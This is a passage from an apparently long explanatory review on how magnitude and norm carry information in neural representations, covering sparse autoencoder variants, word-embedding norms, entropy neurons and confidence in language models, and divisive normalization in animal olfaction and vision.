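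### Distances to prototypes

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE without these restrictions, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, or SpaDE. It scored 1.0 on both the outer and the inner cluster. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the latents with the nearest prototypes are active:

f(x) = sparsemax(−λ‖x − p_1‖², …, −λ‖x − p_M‖²)

Here p_i is the prototype of latent i, and sparsemax turns the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Unlike softmax, it gives low scores a weight of exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

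If only the two nearest prototypes matter and their squared distances from x differ by Δ, the nearer one has the weight (1 + λΔ)/2 and the other has the rest. Once λΔ reaches 1, the nearer one has all the weight. With prototypes at 2, 4 and 8 along a line and λ = 1, the latents take these values:

| Coefficient | Recipe latent | Review latent | Contract latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
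| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The review latent is active only between 2.75 and 6.125, so it isolates a middle band. But it has the same value at 4 and at 5, so it loses any difference in degree between them. A smaller λ would make the values change more gradually, but the latents would overlap more.

SpaDE may also split one graded feature into several latents. If temperature rose steadily along a line, SpaDE could place prototypes at cool, warm and hot, and the three latents would look like separate concepts. In the cluster experiment, it divided one of the six concepts into two subclusters, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that too much sparsity can produce latents for special cases. A row of SpaDE latents along a line could therefore reflect either intensity coding or bands.

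Distance is also a less natural measure when an activation contains many features at once. A cookbook review could be closer to a recipe than to a review of another product. SpaDE might then need separate prototypes for many combinations of features, even if all reviews had the same coefficient along d. The experiments cover only mutually exclusive concepts, so they do not test for this problem.

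### Activations from trained networks

Hindupur and colleagues also tested the SAEs on real activations. They trained small two-layer transformers on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and used the parts of speech as concepts. For images, they used DINOv2, a vision model, and ten classes of photographs. SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly. They also had the highest F1 in every image class, with a perfect score for a few, such as the tench (a fish) and the French horn.

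These results suggest that many natural categories are hard to isolate with a half-space. They are not evidence that magnitude is the reason, because a category can be surrounded by others without sharing a direction with any of them.

Zhang and colleagues' text data come closer to an ordered line. They used embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) of sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. One-star sentences were the easiest to separate from the rest with a linear classifier, and four-star sentences were the hardest. This is expected if the ratings lie roughly in order along a direction, because a single flat boundary can cut off an end of the scale but not a level in between. Four-star sentences may also be hard to tell from five-star ones however the model represents them.

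In these data and a set of image embeddings, the best ReLU score for 13 of the 15 concepts came from combining several latents. For 12 of the 15, the best overall score came from a single TopK latent, perhaps because competition among latents had already given it a more complicated receptive field.

### Opposite sides of zero

The simplest way to put two meanings on one line is to use positive values for one and negative values for the other. One boundary is enough to separate them, so ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs can all do so with only one extra latent, by using two latents with opposite decoder directions.

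Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, propose an SAE that keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the pre-activations are −5, 3 and 1 and k = 1, TopK keeps 3, while AbsTopK keeps −5. In one of their examples, a latent is positive for the word "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

In tests on four language models, the largest of them Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK usually had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU. On six benchmark tasks at two layers of each model, it had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. This is a clear advantage, though not the win across the entire suite that the AbsTopK paper claims.

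*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) presents a second design, adapted from the Gated SAE. A latent is zero while its gate value lies between a negative and a positive threshold. Beyond either threshold, a separate path sets the latent's signed value, which avoids shrinkage. If a fraction p of features came in exactly opposite pairs, an SAE that needed H latents would need only H(1 − p/2) with this design.

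Wieciech and colleagues compared signed SAEs with ordinary Gated SAEs at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. With 16,384 latents, the signed SAE reconstructed activations about as well as a Gated SAE with 32,768. The difference in R² (the share of variance reconstructed) was between −0.008 and +0.022. This is only weak evidence that most features come in pairs, because halving the Gated SAE changed its R² by about 0.01 at most. A large share of its latents were never active. At equal width, the signed SAE's R² was higher on MLP outputs, by 0.017 and 0.013, but slightly lower on attention outputs.

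An audit in the same paper casts more doubt on the idea of paired concepts. Two language models described the texts that activated each side of 150 signed latents, without seeing the latents' values, and judged how the two sides were related. Of the 135 latents with a consensus judgement, only 2 (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. The sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for random pairings. AbsTopK latents and opposite pairs of latents from ordinary Gated SAEs gave similar results. The models agreed only moderately, and both could make at least partial sense of both sides in just 36% of the signed latents. Still, latents like the one for "man" and "woman" seem to be the exception.

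A typical signed latent therefore seems to have two unrelated meanings on one line, but the SAE may have put them there. Suppose that two equally common features never occur together and that their directions have a cosine similarity c of zero or less. Representing both along the best single direction loses, on average, this share of their squared length:

(1 + c)/2

The loss is zero for exactly opposite directions, a quarter for c = −0.5 and a half for perpendicular directions. An SAE with a limited number of latents might combine two features that the model stores along different directions, even though this adds some loss.

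Interventions can't rule this out. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to various positive and negative values and recorded how the model's next-token predictions changed. The strongest positive and negative values had largely opposite effects, with an average score of 0.83, where 1 means exactly opposite. Edits of the same size along random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because both signs damaged the predictions in similar ways. But opposite effects don't require opposite meanings. If one side of a latent stood for gardening and the other for tax law, moving it towards gardening could make words about tax law less likely.

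### Looking for bands in a trained SAE

A standard SAE would probably put a set of bands in one latent, so a researcher could start by sorting that latent's inputs by value. Several separate peaks in the histogram would be a reason to look closer, although a graded property can also produce peaks and noise can blur real bands together. The researcher could then adapt the method from the audit of signed latents. Without seeing the values, judges would describe texts from different ranges of positive values, and compare texts from different ranges with texts from the same range. In the audit, judges called two sets of texts from the same side related in 75% of cases, so a similar level of disagreement should be expected even when the meaning doesn't change.

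If the ranges did differ, the other latents could show whether interference was responsible. For example, if a bridge latent has low values on ferry texts and a separate ferry latent is active on the same texts, the low values are poor evidence for a band.

An SAE could also represent bands with two latents that have nearly the same direction but different thresholds. The lower band would then be the inputs that activate the first latent but not the second. Zhang and colleagues looked at regions of this general form in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. A rule described the tokens well in 31% of cases where both latents were active, but in only 1–4% of cases where one was active and the other was not. Regions where only one latent is active are thus rarely meaningful, but this is only indirect evidence about bands, because two latents can overlap without sharing a direction.

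A researcher could also train SpaDE on the same activations and look for prototypes that lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. A graded feature could produce the same pattern, so these prototypes would be evidence of separate concepts only if the texts near them differed in more than degree.

The results from language models so far, including Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose's documentation-string latent and Haider and colleagues' range edits to SAE latents, do not demonstrate bands. In Wieciech and colleagues' interventions, the effect on predictions mostly rose or fell steadily as the latent's value changed, with average rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.99. Separate bands would tend to disturb that pattern, but Wieciech and colleagues tried only seven values for each latent and could easily have missed a narrow band.

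## What vector norms carry: word frequency, informativeness and confidence

The norm of a whole vector can vary systematically with the input, though it is a poor guide to any one feature. In word embeddings, the norm depends on how often a word occurs and how specific its contexts are. At a language model's output, the norm can affect how confident a prediction is without changing which word ranks first.

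### Frequency and context in word embeddings

The program word2vec learns one vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. Researchers usually compare these vectors by angle and ignore their length. Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, looked at length instead, using vectors trained on about 29,000 abstracts of physics papers. The months are a convenient test, because in these abstracts most of them serve only to date a school or conference:

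| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
| march | 37 | 4.90 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

Among words with similar contexts, the more frequent ones have longer vectors. "May" is an exception because it is usually a verb rather than the month, so it appears in many kinds of sentences. During training, each occurrence of a word moves its vector in a direction that depends on the context, so these moves add up when the contexts are similar and partly cancel when they vary. Across the whole vocabulary, length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell, since very common words tend to occur in many different contexts. The vector for "black", which mostly appeared in "black hole", had length 3.24, while the vector for "also", a word of similar frequency, had length 1.67.

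Frequency and variety of context are hard to separate in ordinary text, so Wilson and Schakel (2015) altered the text of Wikipedia in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several invented words. The first replaced about half of the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on. The invented words had the same contexts but different frequencies, and the more frequent ones had longer vectors.

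In a second experiment, the invented words were equally frequent, but some of their occurrences were at random places in the text. As the random share rose from zero to 100%, vector length fell roughly linearly. A meaningless word scattered evenly through the corpus had a vector length of about 2.5, regardless of how often it occurred. A word with no particular context therefore has a nonzero vector, and distance from that vector may measure specificity better than distance from zero.

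### Norm as information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, give a mathematical account of what the length measures. Let p(w′) be the overall frequency of a word w′ in the corpus, and p(w′|w) its frequency among the neighbours of the word w. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution departs from the first:

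KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)], summed over all words w′

Suppose a corpus has three words, with overall frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a word's neighbours have the same frequencies, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If they have frequencies 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.1 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.33 + 0.8 log 4, or about 0.84 with natural logarithms. In the corpus that Oyama and colleagues used, "the" has a divergence of 0.04 and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, has 10.24. They call this quantity information gain because it measures how much seeing w changes which words to expect nearby.

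The link to length comes from the form of the model. A perfectly trained skip-gram model, one of the two versions of word2vec, would satisfy

p(w′|w) = νq(w′) exp(u_w · v_w′)

where u_w is the vector of w, v_w′ is a second vector that the model learns for w′ as a neighbour, q is a fixed baseline distribution and ν is a constant. The derivation has three steps:

1. Assume that some vector u_0 would produce the overall distribution p(w′), and let δ = u_w − u_0. Then log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)] equals δ · v_w′ plus a number that is the same for every w′.
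2. At δ = 0 the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is 0. Since it can never be negative, this is its minimum, and the first-order term in δ vanishes.
3. The leading term is half the variance of δ · v_w′ over words drawn from the overall distribution. This gives 2KL(w) ≈ δᵀGδ, where G is the covariance matrix of the vectors v_w′.

Doubling δ therefore quadruples the divergence. If the vectors v_w′ vary equally in all directions, δᵀGδ is a multiple of the squared length of δ. Otherwise, it is a multiple of the squared length only after a linear transformation of δ that accounts for G. Training does not produce u_0, so Oyama and colleagues use the frequency-weighted average of the word vectors in its place.

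The approximation is good for small δ. Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, equally common overall, with v = 1 and v = −1. For δ = 0.2 the true divergence is 0.0196 and the formula gives 0.02, but for δ = 2 the true value is 0.60 and the formula gives 2. So the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee a linear relationship for highly specific words. In practice, a straight line fit well even for the untransformed vectors, with an R² of 0.831 between the squared norm and the divergence among words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

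### Removing the effect of frequency

Rare words seem specific partly because there is so little data on them. If a word occurs once and the window covers five words on each side, it has only ten neighbours, and their distribution will differ greatly from that of the whole corpus whatever the word means. Oyama and colleagues measured this sampling error by shuffling all the words in the corpus ten times, which destroys real associations but preserves frequencies. They then subtracted the divergence that remained after shuffling from the divergence in the original corpus.

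Training new embeddings on every shuffled corpus would have taken too long, so for the squared norm they subtracted the third percentile of the values for words with similar frequency. They tested both measures on two kinds of task. The first two rows below give the AUROC, which is the chance that a random proper noun scores higher than a random verb or adjective. Guessing gives 0.5. The last row gives the accuracy in picking the more general word of a pair such as "cat" and "munchkin".

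| Task | Squared norm | Squared norm, corrected | KL divergence | KL divergence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper nouns and verbs | 0.656 | 0.842 | 0.651 | 0.826 |
| Proper nouns and adjectives | 0.626 | 0.728 | 0.613 | 0.699 |
| More general word of a pair | 59.5% | 68.8% | 57.2% | 64.4% |

The correction matters most for the pairs. Without it, the squared norm was right 94% of the time when the general word was the more frequent one but only 25% of the time when it was the rarer one, so the norm mostly reflected frequency. With the correction, it was right 76% and 62% of the time, respectively.

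Their keyword test ranked each document's words by frequency multiplied by divergence instead of using the norm, because a single document is too short to train embeddings on. This ranking did better than frequency alone, or frequency multiplied by entropy, on 10 of 15 datasets. The result supports information gain as a measure of importance, but the norm only indirectly.

Different words can have vectors of nearly the same length. In the physics abstracts, the vectors for "june" and "school" have lengths of 5.95 and 5.97, and only their directions clearly distinguish them. In the skip-gram formula, doubling a word's vector squares the factor exp(u_w · v_w′) for each neighbour, so a factor of 3 becomes 9. The word keeps the same associations, but they become stronger, as intensity coding predicts. The part of the norm that comes from frequency instead reflects how much data the model had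 on the word.

### Familiar images have longer vectors

The amount of training data can also make the norm a rough measure of confidence. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studies image models trained so that two altered copies of a picture get vectors with a small angle between them. Because training depends only on the angle, each step pushes a vector at right angles to itself, which makes it longer. A perpendicular step of length 1 takes a vector from length 5 to √26, or about 5.1. Common kinds of image receive more of these steps, although other factors, such as a penalty on large weights, can shrink the vectors again.

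Models trained on one set of photographs gave shorter vectors to photographs from a different set. Images with longer vectors were easier to classify correctly, and people agreed more about what those images showed. This fits the evidence reading, and researchers can use the information in the norm even though the training objective ignores length.

### The norm as a temperature

A language model's output layer can use length directly. If the layer has no biases, doubling the final vector doubles every logit, and softmax then gives sharper probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the logits for three words are 2, 1 and 0:

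| Final vector multiplied by | Logits | Paris | Lyon | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

Lengthening the vector never changes the ranking of the answers. People who use language models often get the same effect by dividing the logits by a temperature, and doubling the vector is equivalent to halving that temperature. This is the purest case of the evidence reading, since a longer vector means more certainty about the same answer.

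If the output layer has biases, length can also change the answer, so vectors pointing in the same direction can give different answers at different lengths. If London had a bias of 3, it would win with the original vector, with a logit of 3 to Paris's 2. Doubling the vector would raise Paris's logit to 4 and make it win, because London's logit comes entirely from its bias and would stay at 3.

Oyama and colleagues extend their theory to this layer, because softmax has the same mathematical form as the skip-gram model. The squared distance of the final vector from a reference vector should then track the prediction's divergence from the average distribution over words. They tested four language models and found an approximately linear relationship in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though it was less clear than for word embeddings. But this divergence depends on how common the predicted word is as well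 as on the model's confidence. If "the" makes up 6% of all text, a near-certain prediction of "the" has a divergence of about log(1/0.06) = 2.8, while an equally certain prediction of a word that occurs once in a million has a divergence of 13.8.

### Entropy neurons

Most current language models have a normalization layer that rescales the final vector to a standard size just before the output layer. Doubling the whole vector therefore has no effect on the output, but lengthening only part of it can make the prediction less confident. Suppose the vector has a part of length 3 that the output layer uses and a perpendicular part of length 4 that it ignores, for a total length of 5. If the ignored part grows to 9.54, the total length becomes 10, and after rescaling the useful part is half as long as before. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of the top token falls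 from 66.5% to 50.6%.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found MLP neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits, and called them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Stolfo and colleagues showed that these neurons write almost entirely to directions that the output layer maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

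To test the mechanism, they fixed one neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated the edit with the normalization scale held at its original value. The two results barely differed for randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. They found such neurons in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These neurons changed entropy a lot but rarely changed the top prediction.

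The strongest one in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge, slightly worsening correct predictions but preventing very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. It also holds down the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100 again, and its predictions became much more confident the second time. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average during the first pass, the entropy of the repeated part fell by up to 70%.

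They also found neurons that regulate confidence without using the norm. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token distribution.

Entropy neurons sometimes change the model's answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) used prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and fixed a small group of entropy neurons at their average values. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, 0.4% of the answers that came from learned knowledge switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.2% when random groups of neurons were fixed instead. Among answers that matched neither the prompt nor learned knowledge, 2.5% switched to copying, compared with 0.3% for random groups.

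These effects are larger than chance but small. Rescaling alone can't change which logit is largest, so the switches must come from the neurons' remaining direct effect on the logits or from fixed offsets added after the rescaling. Tighidet and colleagues also found that in Llama-3-8B the entropy neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so large weights don't reliably identify them.

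### Does the norm predict correctness?

The closest test in language models gives little reason to expect that the norm of a hidden state helps predict whether an answer is correct, as it should if models used the norm as a general measure of confidence. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes to classify texts by truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given the full activation vector were 58% to 93% accurate, and rescaling every vector to norm 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. Probes given only the norm were 45% to 58% accurate, which is close to guessing.

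The result was the same for Gemma 2, where norms vary far more than in the other models. At a layer three quarters of the way through, the standard deviation of the last prompt token's norm was 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. Large variation in the norm is therefore not evidence that it represents these properties. However, a linear probe on the norm alone would miss a property that occurs only at intermediate norms. The labels also described texts that the researchers supplied, rather than the correctness of the model's own answers.

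Studies of correctness usually give a probe the whole hidden state, and even that often adds little to simpler signals:

- *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting whether a chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer. A baseline that used only the text reached 0.77 to 0.78.
- In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness before the model had stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.758. Across different questions, simple features of the question such as its length did about as well, though the hidden states still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question.
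- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict when misleading shortcuts in physics problems would sway a model, which is not quite the same as correctness. The probe's advantage over the entropy of the model's output was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

The norm is computed from the hidden state, so a sufficiently flexible probe could already use it. A linear probe can't compute a norm, so adding it might give the probe new information, but none of these studies tests the norm separately. *Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a norm among 70 features for predicting correctness. That norm comes from a separate BERT model that processes the finished answer, so it isn't evidence about the norms inside the model that wrote the answer.

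### Confidence as distance along an axis

There is better evidence for confidence as a coefficient along one direction. When a model chooses between answers A and B, the difference between their logits is

ℓ_A − ℓ_B = (w_A − w_B) · h

where h is the final vector after normalization, w_A and w_B are the output weights, and any biases are left out. This is proportional to the coefficient of h along the direction from w_B to w_A. Its sign determines the answer, and its size determines how strongly the model prefers it. Since normalization keeps the length of h roughly constant, the size depends mostly on the angle between h and this axis.

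Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested whether this distance behaves like the evidence variable in theories of human and animal decisions. In those theories, the brain adds noise to the true strength of the evidence and chooses according to the sign of the result. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average distance from zero is then:

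| True strength of the evidence | Correct choices | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 2 (easy) | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As questions get easier, confidence rises for correct answers and falls for mistakes, because noise rarely pushes the result far to the wrong side of zero on an easy question. A score can tend to be higher for correct answers without showing this pattern.

Kumaran and colleagues showed models images such as a pair of patches, one with slightly more contrast. At each level of difficulty, they varied irrelevant details, such as the patches' exact position, as a source of noise. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger logit difference predicted a correct answer even among images of equal difficulty. On the contrast task, the logit difference grew with the strength of the evidence when the model was correct (a slope of 8.08) and shrank when it was wrong (−1.11), as the theory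 predicts. All four models they studied showed this pattern on simple visual tasks and a memory task. In complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness among items of equal difficulty, but the full pattern disappeared.

On the simple tasks, then, the sign of a single coefficient indicates the answer, and its size measures the evidence for that answer. A model's stated confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", seems to depend on a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering the activation that produces the first token of the answer did not affect the confidence that the model later stated.

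## How sensory systems keep identity apart from intensity

An animal has to recognise an odour whether it is faint or strong. Rats can do so over a 50,000-fold range of intensity, according to *Mushroom body output neurons MBON-a1/a2 define an odor intensity channel*, a study of fly larvae. As an odour gets stronger, receptor neurons in the nose fire faster, and neurons that did not respond to the weak odour begin to do so. If the firing rate of each type of receptor neuron is one entry in an activation vector, a change in concentration can alter both the vector's length and its direction. The brain needs to recognise the odour despite both changes while also keeping track of its strength, which helps the animal find the source.

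### Dividing by the total

Many sensory circuits divide each neuron's response by the activity of a larger group of neurons, called the pool. This is divisive normalization:

R_i = x_i^n / (σ^n + Σ x_j^n)

Here x_i is the input that drives neuron i, and the sum runs over the whole pool, including neuron i. The constant σ sets how strong the input must be before the responses level off. The exponent n exaggerates the differences between strong and weak inputs. (Versions fitted to real neurons also multiply the result by a maximum firing rate.)

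The table shows the responses of two neurons with n = 1 and σ = 1. For comparison, the last column shows their responses if each neuron levels off independently, following x_i/(1 + x_i).

| Inputs | Responses with a shared pool | Responses without a pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.21 and 0.07 | 0.23 and 0.09 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.50 |
| 30 and 10 | 0.73 and 0.24 | 0.97 and 0.91 |

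With a shared pool, the first neuron always responds three times as strongly as the second. Raising the inputs from (3, 1) to (30, 10) increases the total response only from 0.8 to 0.98. Without a pool, both neurons approach their maximum and the difference between them almost disappears. The shared pool therefore preserves the direction of the vector while limiting its length. The total response still carries some information about intensity, because it grows considerably while the inputs are weak compared with σ.

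With an exponent of n = 2, inputs in the ratio 3:1 give responses in the ratio 9:1 at every intensity. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images, have an average exponent of about 2.

Physiologists developed this equation in the early 1990s to explain responses in V1. It has since also fitted data from the retina, the auditory cortex, the fly's olfactory system and neurons in monkeys that encode the value of a choice. The equation describes a computation that different circuits can carry out in different ways. In the fly, inhibition through the neurotransmitter GABA does much of the work, but in mammalian V1 it seems to have little or no role in some essential aspects of normalization. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* instead describes a circuit that normalizes by adjusting how strongly neurons amplify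 each other's activity. (Normalization layers in artificial networks also divide by a pooled quantity.)

### Normalization in the fruit fly

In the fruit fly, all receptor neurons of one type send their signals to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of connections in the antennal lobe. There they drive projection neurons, which carry the signal further into the brain. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010) used this arrangement in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes* to control a neuron's own input separately from the activity of the pool.

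Researchers recorded from projection neurons in the glomerulus VM7 while presenting two odours in 20 combinations of concentrations. The "private" odour, 2-butanone, activated only the receptor neurons of VM7. The "public" odour, pentyl acetate, activated many other types of receptor neuron but not those of VM7. The public odour reduced the projection neurons' response to the private one, and stronger public odours reduced it more. Drugs that block GABA receptors removed the effect.

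Inhibition could work by raising the input needed to reach the maximum firing rate, or by lowering the maximum itself. Olsen and colleagues got a better fit from the first version, which they call input gain control:

PN = R_max · ORN^1.5 / (ORN^1.5 + σ^1.5 + s^1.5)

Here PN and ORN are the firing rates of the projection neuron and its receptor neurons, and s is the amount of suppression. In both glomeruli that the researchers studied in detail, s grew in proportion to the total activity of all receptor neurons, which they estimated from the electrical field in the antenna. For odours they had not used to build the model, the equation's predictions accounted for 95% of the variance in responses in VM7 and 87% in the second glomerulus, DL5.

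Olsen and colleagues applied the normalization equation to existing recordings of 24 receptor types and 176 odour stimuli. In the receptor neurons, the direction of greatest variance mostly reflected intensity and accounted for 49% of the variance. Making responses level off without dividing them by pooled activity left this share at 52%, while adding normalization cut it to 25%.

They also trained simulated threshold units to respond to one odour at three concentrations and ignore 18 others. The units did relatively poorly with unmodified receptor responses, because the responses to weak and strong versions of an odour differed so much in size. They did best with input gain control. Lowering the maximum firing rate instead was less effective, because strong odours then produced weak responses in every glomerulus.

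Fruit flies can also distinguish different concentrations of the same odour. Olsen and colleagues suggest that this is possible because normalization is incomplete, so the strongest odours still produce larger responses than the weakest.

### When the pattern changes with concentration

A shared pool preserves the proportions between inputs, so it can't correct for changes in those proportions. Suppose a weak odour drives three types of receptor neuron at 3, 1 and 0, and a strong one drives them at 30, 20 and 15. The two vectors are 27 degrees apart, and with n = 1, dividing each vector by a single number doesn't change that angle.

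The locust illustrates this problem. Its antennal lobe has about 800 projection neurons, according to *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*. *Neural Circuit Dynamics and Ensemble Coding in the Locust and Fruit Fly* (Jayaraman, 2007) describes experiments in which Jayaraman, Mark Stopfer and Gilles Laurent presented odours at a range of concentrations. Changing the concentration could alter a single neuron's firing pattern as much as changing the odour did, so one neuron was not enough to tell which had changed.

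The pattern across many projection neurons was more informative. It shifted fairly smoothly as the concentration rose, and the patterns for one odour at different concentrations formed a cluster, separate from those for other odours. Projection neurons send their output to the locust's about 50,000 Kenyon cells. Each cell responded to few odours, and some cells responded over a much wider range of concentrations than others. An odour's identity therefore corresponded to a region of activation space, and its concentration to a position within that region. Ling et al. (2025) likewise found that intensity slightly changes the combination of active neurons in the locust. By contrast, when the animal adapts to an odour, the same neurons stay active but respond less.

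In mice, the timing of responses helps to keep an odour's identity apart from its concentration. The receptors most sensitive to an odour respond first in each sniff, whatever the concentration, and less sensitive ones respond later. Bolding and Franks (2018), in *Recurrent cortical circuits implement concentration-invariant odor coding*, recorded from the olfactory bulb, the first relay in the brain, and from the piriform cortex, which receives its output. They gave awake mice two odours at four concentrations each, and other odours at a single concentration. In the bulb, responses to one odour at different concentrations were as dissimilar as responses to different odours. In the cortex, responses to one odour at different concentrations were significantly more alike than responses to different odours.

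More than half of the cortical responses came within 60 milliseconds of inhalation. The first cortical neurons to fire excited inhibitory neurons, which then suppressed the cortex for the rest of the sniff, even though the olfactory bulb was still sending signals. The cortex therefore responded mainly to the most sensitive receptors and responded little to the less specific signals that arrived later.

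To test this explanation, Bolding and Franks used tetanus toxin to stop about 60% of the main cortical neurons on one side of the brain from passing on signals. The neurons could still fire, but they could no longer excite each other or the inhibitory neurons. Their responses became larger and longer and rose steeply with concentration. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to recognise odours at some concentrations and tested it at other concentrations. It worked well on recordings from the untreated side but failed almost completely on those from the treated side.

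The toxin also made the bulb more active, because the cortex normally sends signals back to restrain it, so Bolding and Franks stimulated the bulb directly with light. Untreated cortex responded strongly at first and then returned to baseline, while treated cortex stayed active as long as the light was on. This supports the explanation that the cortex itself cuts off the later signals. The experiment couldn't show whether mice without this circuit misidentify odours, because the toxin also blocks the cortex's output to the rest of the brain.

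However, *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* found that the overall pattern of activity in the piriform cortex of anaesthetised mice changed substantially as odour concentration increased. A substantial fraction of the odour-selective neurons still responded in much the same way across concentrations, and these neurons were enough to identify the odour. Such neurons were more common in the cortex than in the olfactory bulb.

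### Where the information about intensity goes

If normalization and inhibition keep total activity nearly constant, the brain must represent odour strength in some other way. Bolding and Franks (2017), in *Complementary codes for odor identity and intensity in olfactory cortex*, found that knowing which cortical neurons fired was enough to identify an odour. Concentration had no consistent relation to the number of spikes, but it did affect their timing. One group of neurons responded quickly at almost every concentration, and a second group responded sooner as the odour grew stronger. The same population could therefore represent identity by which neurons fired and intensity by the timing of their spikes.

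Intensity can also change which neurons respond most. *An evolutionarily conserved scheme for reformatting odor concentration in early olfactory circuits* reanalysed recordings of second-order neurons, which receive signals from the receptor neurons, in locusts, zebrafish and mice. Their average response hardly changed with concentration, but the responses of individual neurons changed in different ways. In the locust, about 31% of responses rose with concentration, 26% fell, 23% rose and then fell, and 21% fell and then rose. In all three species, a classifier could identify the concentration of a given odour from the combination of responses with at least 96% accuracy.

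Normalization can produce this variety even if every receptor neuron fires faster as the odour gets stronger. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 3 to 6 while the total input rises from 4 to 40. With n = 1 and σ = 1, its response falls from 3/5 = 0.6 to 6/41 = 0.15, because its share of the total has fallen. In the simulations, all the normalized responses rose with concentration unless some receptor neurons overtook others in firing rate. Leong, Wharton and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence in the mouse olfactory bulb that inhibition between glomeruli makes some responses rise and then fall.

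A neuron whose response falls as an odour gets stronger does not measure the amount of odour, and its activity is informative only together with that of other neurons. The same is true of a single latent on Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for character counts. One reviewer of the study of locusts, zebrafish and mice questioned whether animals need to represent concentration over such a wide range. A classifier can decode concentration accurately, which shows that the information is available, but animals may not use all of it.

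### Orientation and contrast in vision

Vision poses a similar problem. Many V1 neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and they fire faster when the edge has higher contrast. A moderate firing rate could therefore mean a low-contrast edge at the preferred angle or a high-contrast edge at a slightly different one.

With a simple threshold, a neuron would respond to a wider range of edge angles as contrast increased. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 10 from an edge at its preferred angle, 6 from an edge 20 degrees away and 3 from one 40 degrees away, and that it fires in proportion to the amount above 5. Its responses are 5, 1 and 0. Doubling the contrast doubles the inputs to 20, 12 and 6, and the responses become 15, 7 and 1, so the neuron now also responds to the edge 40 degrees away. Researchers call this the iceberg effect because raising the input lifts more of the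 response curve above the threshold, like an iceberg rising out of the water.

*Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* describes studies in cats, ferrets and squirrels that did not find this widening. Higher contrast increased the responses, but the range of angles stayed the same. Normalization explains this result if the response is the product of two separate factors:

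R = γ(θ − φ) · c^n / (σ^n + c^n)

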